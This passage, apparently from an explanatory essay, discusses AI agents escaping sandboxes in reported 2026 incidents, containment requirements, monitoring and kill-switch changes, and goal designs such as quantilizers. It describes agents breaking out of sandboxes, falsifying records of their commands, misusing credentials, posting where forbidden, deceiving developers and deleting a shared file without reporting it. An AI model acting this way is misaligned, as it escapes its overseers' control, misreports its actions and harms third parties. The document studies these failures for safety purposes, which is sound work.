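The same reader argued that a system can do severe harm without a hidden long-term plan if it has a narrow goal, real tools, persistence and weak limits on what it can reach. Two of the reader's examples come from OpenAI's reports and involve tasks unrelated to hacking. In one, a model working to improve the training of a small language model was told to post its results only on the messaging service Slack. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to keep an ordinary data-processing job running, and it searched for hidden login details and moved them between machines without permission. OpenAI says such behaviour was rare and may not carry over directly from internal use to its public products.

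The reader also imagined a programmer who asks an agent to study how speeding affects a neighbourhood. The best evidence is in a private network of cameras that read number plates. The reader did not predict that the agent would break into the network, but thought nobody could safely assume it wouldn't.

In the cancer scenario, the system might likewise take over a hospital's computers for a weekend, find a cure and stop. It would not have sought lasting power or resisted any attempt to switch it off, but patients who depended on those computers could have died in the meantime.

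## Would a stronger sandbox or a different goal prevent it?

To take over a hospital's computers for a weekend, a system has to get out of its sandbox and has to rank that plan above the ones its researchers allow. Researchers can therefore try to strengthen the sandbox or change the system's goal.

### What a sandbox has to do

In 2016 Babcock and colleagues set out six requirements for a "container", their term for a sandbox strong enough to test an AI whose abilities and motives nobody fully understands. OpenAI's set-up in July 2026 failed to meet at least four of the requirements.

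| Requirement | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The AI has no unintended way to send, receive or store information. | Agents left messages in the internal package store and used it to reach the internet. |
| Tests that run at the same time cannot communicate. | About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages. |
| The AI does not control the records of what it did. | In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command. |
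| Reliable checks shut the AI down if it starts to escape, and it can neither remove them nor study them in detail. | OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run, and the company learned only after the attack that its own agents were responsible. |
| Researchers can restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. | Nobody has reported tampering with hardware. In June, though, agents created administrator accounts on the package store that would have outlasted their runs. |
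| The same inputs give the same result, so that researchers can repeat and study a fault. | Unknown. The outside investigators could not rerun the internal model. |

Babcock and colleagues expected any single barrier to have flaws that an AI might be the first to find. They proposed several overlapping layers, so that the AI could attack an outer layer only after breaking through the inner ones. Alarms would let the developers shut it down before it got any further. Routes that let an AI skip several layers were the most urgent to close. The package store was one such route, because a single flaw in its software was enough to get past the other barriers.

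Disconnecting the whole test from the internet would have protected Hugging Face. But *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) points out that taking a computer offline does nothing to protect a test's results, monitoring or hardware. Without internet access, OpenAI's agents could still have used the store as a message board and falsified their records.

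Stronger containment also makes an AI harder to develop and less useful. Babcock and colleagues call a measure light if it takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library, medium if it noticeably slows the work, and heavy if it severely limits what researchers can do with the AI. One heavy measure is to let the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Like the oracle that doesn't know it exists, such a system would be safer mainly because it could do much less. The 2017 guidelines warn that if a container hinders their work too much, researchers may disable an important part of it.

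### The case that it was an engineering failure

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, because the fault lay more in the set-up around the models than in what the models were trying to do. The agents could produce false records of their own actions. People and programs rely on such records to enforce rules during a run and to reconstruct it afterwards. Haldar thinks the records should be stored where the agent can't write to them, in a form that allows additions but no changes. Haldar also says the sandboxes lacked ordinary monitoring of incoming and outgoing traffic, which any experienced operations engineer would ask for.

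Haldar accepts that OpenAI had a reason for its permissive instructions and harness, which was to see what the models could do without restrictions. But Haldar would examine the harness closely before turning to alignment for an explanation.

Much of what OpenAI and the outside investigators found supports this diagnosis. The agents shared a service that should not have connected them, and staff let the test continue after an alert in June. Break-ins fell sharply when OpenAI ran a model with the Codex harness and instructions, but this only partly supports Haldar, since the instructions may have changed what the model tried to do.

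Better records would have given investigators a more reliable account but would not have kept the agents in the sandbox. Repairing the known flaw did not keep them in either. After OpenAI replaced the package store, agents found another way through it in less than two days.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, gave the main reply to the engineering view in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Developers can strengthen a sandbox, but in six months their agents will be much more capable, and if the agents' motives haven't changed, they will search just as hard for holes. She wants developers, researchers and governments to agree on minimum standards for training models that are not motivated to cheat.

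*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives some idea of how fast agents are improving. It describes a practice network, modelled on a company's, whose design had passed a security review and in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack, failed all twelve tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, completed all twelve. GPT-6 Astra completed eleven before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last one.

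A well-built sandbox could be a harder target, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a company network has to let many people in and out. Still, a defence that holds against one model may not hold against its successor a few months later. OpenAI saw a similar change when a model spent an hour getting past its sandbox to post results on GitHub, after earlier models had found no way through and had given up on posting there.

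### OpenAI's changes after July

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's first set of changes. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and began to rebuild its networks so that a break-in at one of them would not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power the monitored models need, which would probably make it a medium measure on Babcock and colleagues' scale.

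On 20 September, a research model got out of a training environment that was supposed to be offline. While working on a research question, it used a gap in the network filtering to ask a chatbot outside the company a question. This breach was much smaller than the one in July, but the task was closer to the cancer scenario because nobody had asked the model to attack anything.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to resume training that model and instead planned a new run with more alignment work.

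Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that models in training now use a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. This removes some of the reason to break out as well as the means, since a model can look things up without leaving the sandbox. It helps only if the copy contains what the model needs. In May, an agent started leaving notes for other agents because it lacked a single protein file.

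OpenAI also has its own strongest models attack the new barriers. Babcock and colleagues suggested in 2016 that human security researchers do something similar. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the attacking agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. OpenAI could then fix those flaws before a model in training found them. But the agents had defeated the same kinds of barrier as in July, even though engineers had spent weeks strengthening the environment.

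To stop runs faster, the company built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output also stops if the system itself fails. The halt happens on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Given September's alert times, a prompt decision would have ended that run in less than 19 minutes.

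The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic check triggers the switch. In June, OpenAI's staff knew about suspicious traffic and chose not to stop the test, so a faster switch would not have helped. The switch also works only while the model runs on OpenAI's servers. It could halt all the agents in the July attack, but not a copy of the model running on someone else's machine.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings these measures together and divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises what changes at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model in their work, it can reach the internet and the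 company's messages and source code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on safeguards that block or report dangerous actions.

A cancer researcher's AI system could spend its trial period in a sealed environment, but to be of much use it would eventually need current medical data and contact with laboratories. Babcock and colleagues accepted in 2017 that containment was not a long-term solution. They saw it as a way to test systems that might one day be safe without it. Such systems would need to have learned what people value and to let their developers correct them. Developers were unlikely to get this right at the first attempt, so they would need a contained environment where they could make mistakes.

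### Goals that make breaking out less worthwhile

In the drug-search example, the system breaks out because 500 extra machines raise its chance of finding a cure from 0.1 to 50.1 percent, and nothing counts against the plan. Each proposal for a safer goal changes a different part of the comparison between breaking out and staying in the sandbox.

One way to change the goal is to give the system a job it can finish. Suppose the researchers ask it to test a particular list of 1,000 compounds and report the results. Its own machine can do that before the project ends, so extra machines would add almost nothing, and even a small risk of detection would deter it from breaking out to get them.

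But the researchers now have to choose the 1,000 compounds, which was the hard part of the problem. A limited job also gives no protection if the system can't finish it by permitted means. Each agent in the July test only had to retrieve one flag, but some of the tasks were impossible. When an agent has no chance of succeeding within the rules, any plan that might work looks better, however likely the agent is to be caught.

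Another proposal is to penalize the system for side effects. The system would compare each plan with doing nothing and subtract value for whatever the plan would change. But a cure for cancer would be an enormous change, so a penalty on every change would discourage the cure along with the break-in.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a narrower penalty, which applies when an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Suppose one of those goals is to find the one compound in another million that treats Alzheimer's disease. The 500 machines would also raise the system's chance of doing that by 50 percentage points. If the system counts this as a loss of the same size, the loss cancels the gain from breaking out, and even a slight risk of detection makes staying in the sandbox the better plan.

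This also discourages honest ways of getting more computing power. Borrowed machines would increase the system's abilities as much as stolen ones, so it would have no reason to ask the researchers for them. The researchers could exempt any machines they approve, but the system would then gain from deceiving them to get approval.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes changing how the agent chooses instead of what it values. A quantilizer starts from a source of ordinary plans, such as those human researchers would propose. It ranks them by expected value and picks one at random from the best fraction, for example the top 10 percent. An agent that always takes the best plan will break out whenever breaking out ranks first, however unusual that plan is. If one in 10,000 plans from the source involves breaking out, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent will choose such a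 plan at most one time in 1,000, even if those plans rank above all the others.

If the agent picks from the top fraction f of plans, no plan becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was in the original source. Expected harm can't rise by more than that factor, and this limit holds without anyone defining harm in advance. The factor is 10 when f is 0.1 and 1,000 when f is 0.001.

The same limit applies to brilliant plans that are harmless. If only one researcher in 10,000 would think of the approach that leads to a cure, the quantilizer will seldom choose it. Researchers can make f smaller to get better plans, but this weakens the protection. The risk also adds up over many decisions. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking out with each choice, it has about a 63 percent chance of breaking out at least once in 1,000 independent choices. The guarantee also depends on the source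 of plans being safe, and a model that had learned from agents like those in July might not be.

### Training a model to stay within its scope

After July, OpenAI expanded its training against unauthorised actions. It said in August that it was improving the systems that assign rewards to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour more reliably. It was also training models to be more honest about what they had done and to stop exploiting weaknesses in graders, tools and oversight. In the drug-search example, successful training would give the system a large penalty for leaving its bounds, whether or not anyone noticed. The system could still look for the best cure and ask for more machines.

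Training can punish only the breakouts that graders detect. A model that loses reward whenever graders catch it breaking out might learn to stay in the sandbox, or it might learn only to avoid getting caught. Either model would behave well under close monitoring, but the second might still break out when it thought nobody could see it.

Newer models don't always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports pre-release tests in which another AI simulated the model's surroundings, so its actions affected no real systems. AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, but it made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, and it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The filters that would normally block such attacks were off. Some of GPT-6 Astra's training may have come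 before OpenAI's August changes, so the result doesn't show that those changes failed.

### Do the differences between models come from training?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures that look more encouraging. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, the highest rate in the comparison.

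*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan averaged these rates over 25 scenarios and ran each version of a scenario five times. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, Gray Swan asked an agent to free space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list made the same kind of mistake.

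The range shows that a capable agent need not cheat often. GPT-6.2 Astra was among the most capable models available and had one of the lowest rates. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so something those companies do probably lowers the rate. Training can raise it, as reinforcement learning did in the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared.

But Gray Swan compared finished products, which differ in much more than their training against cheating. A more capable model can complete more tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat and would do so less often even if it were no more averse to cheating. Some models may also have recognised that they were being tested. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after a particular kind of training, on tasks it could not complete honestly and in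 settings it took to be real.

Cheating on low-stakes tasks is a bad sign for settings where more is at stake, according to the headline of an article on the results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). It is less certain that a model that behaves well on low-stakes tasks will also behave well when the stakes are higher. A model that leaves a shared file alone might still break a rule to get the computing power for a cancer cure, because it would have much more to gain.

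AISI found that every leading model it tested in cybersecurity exercises cheated on harder tasks without being prompted to. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

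Training has therefore not removed the tendency, but a lower rate would still leave a sandbox with far fewer attempts to stop. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents in July. If 0.8 percent of them tried to break out and the sandbox stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, one or two would succeed. At 62.8 percent, about 126 would. Gray Swan's rates may not apply to break-outs, however. The calculation also treats each attempt as independent, but in July the agents shared what they learned, so many others could soon use a way out that one of them found.
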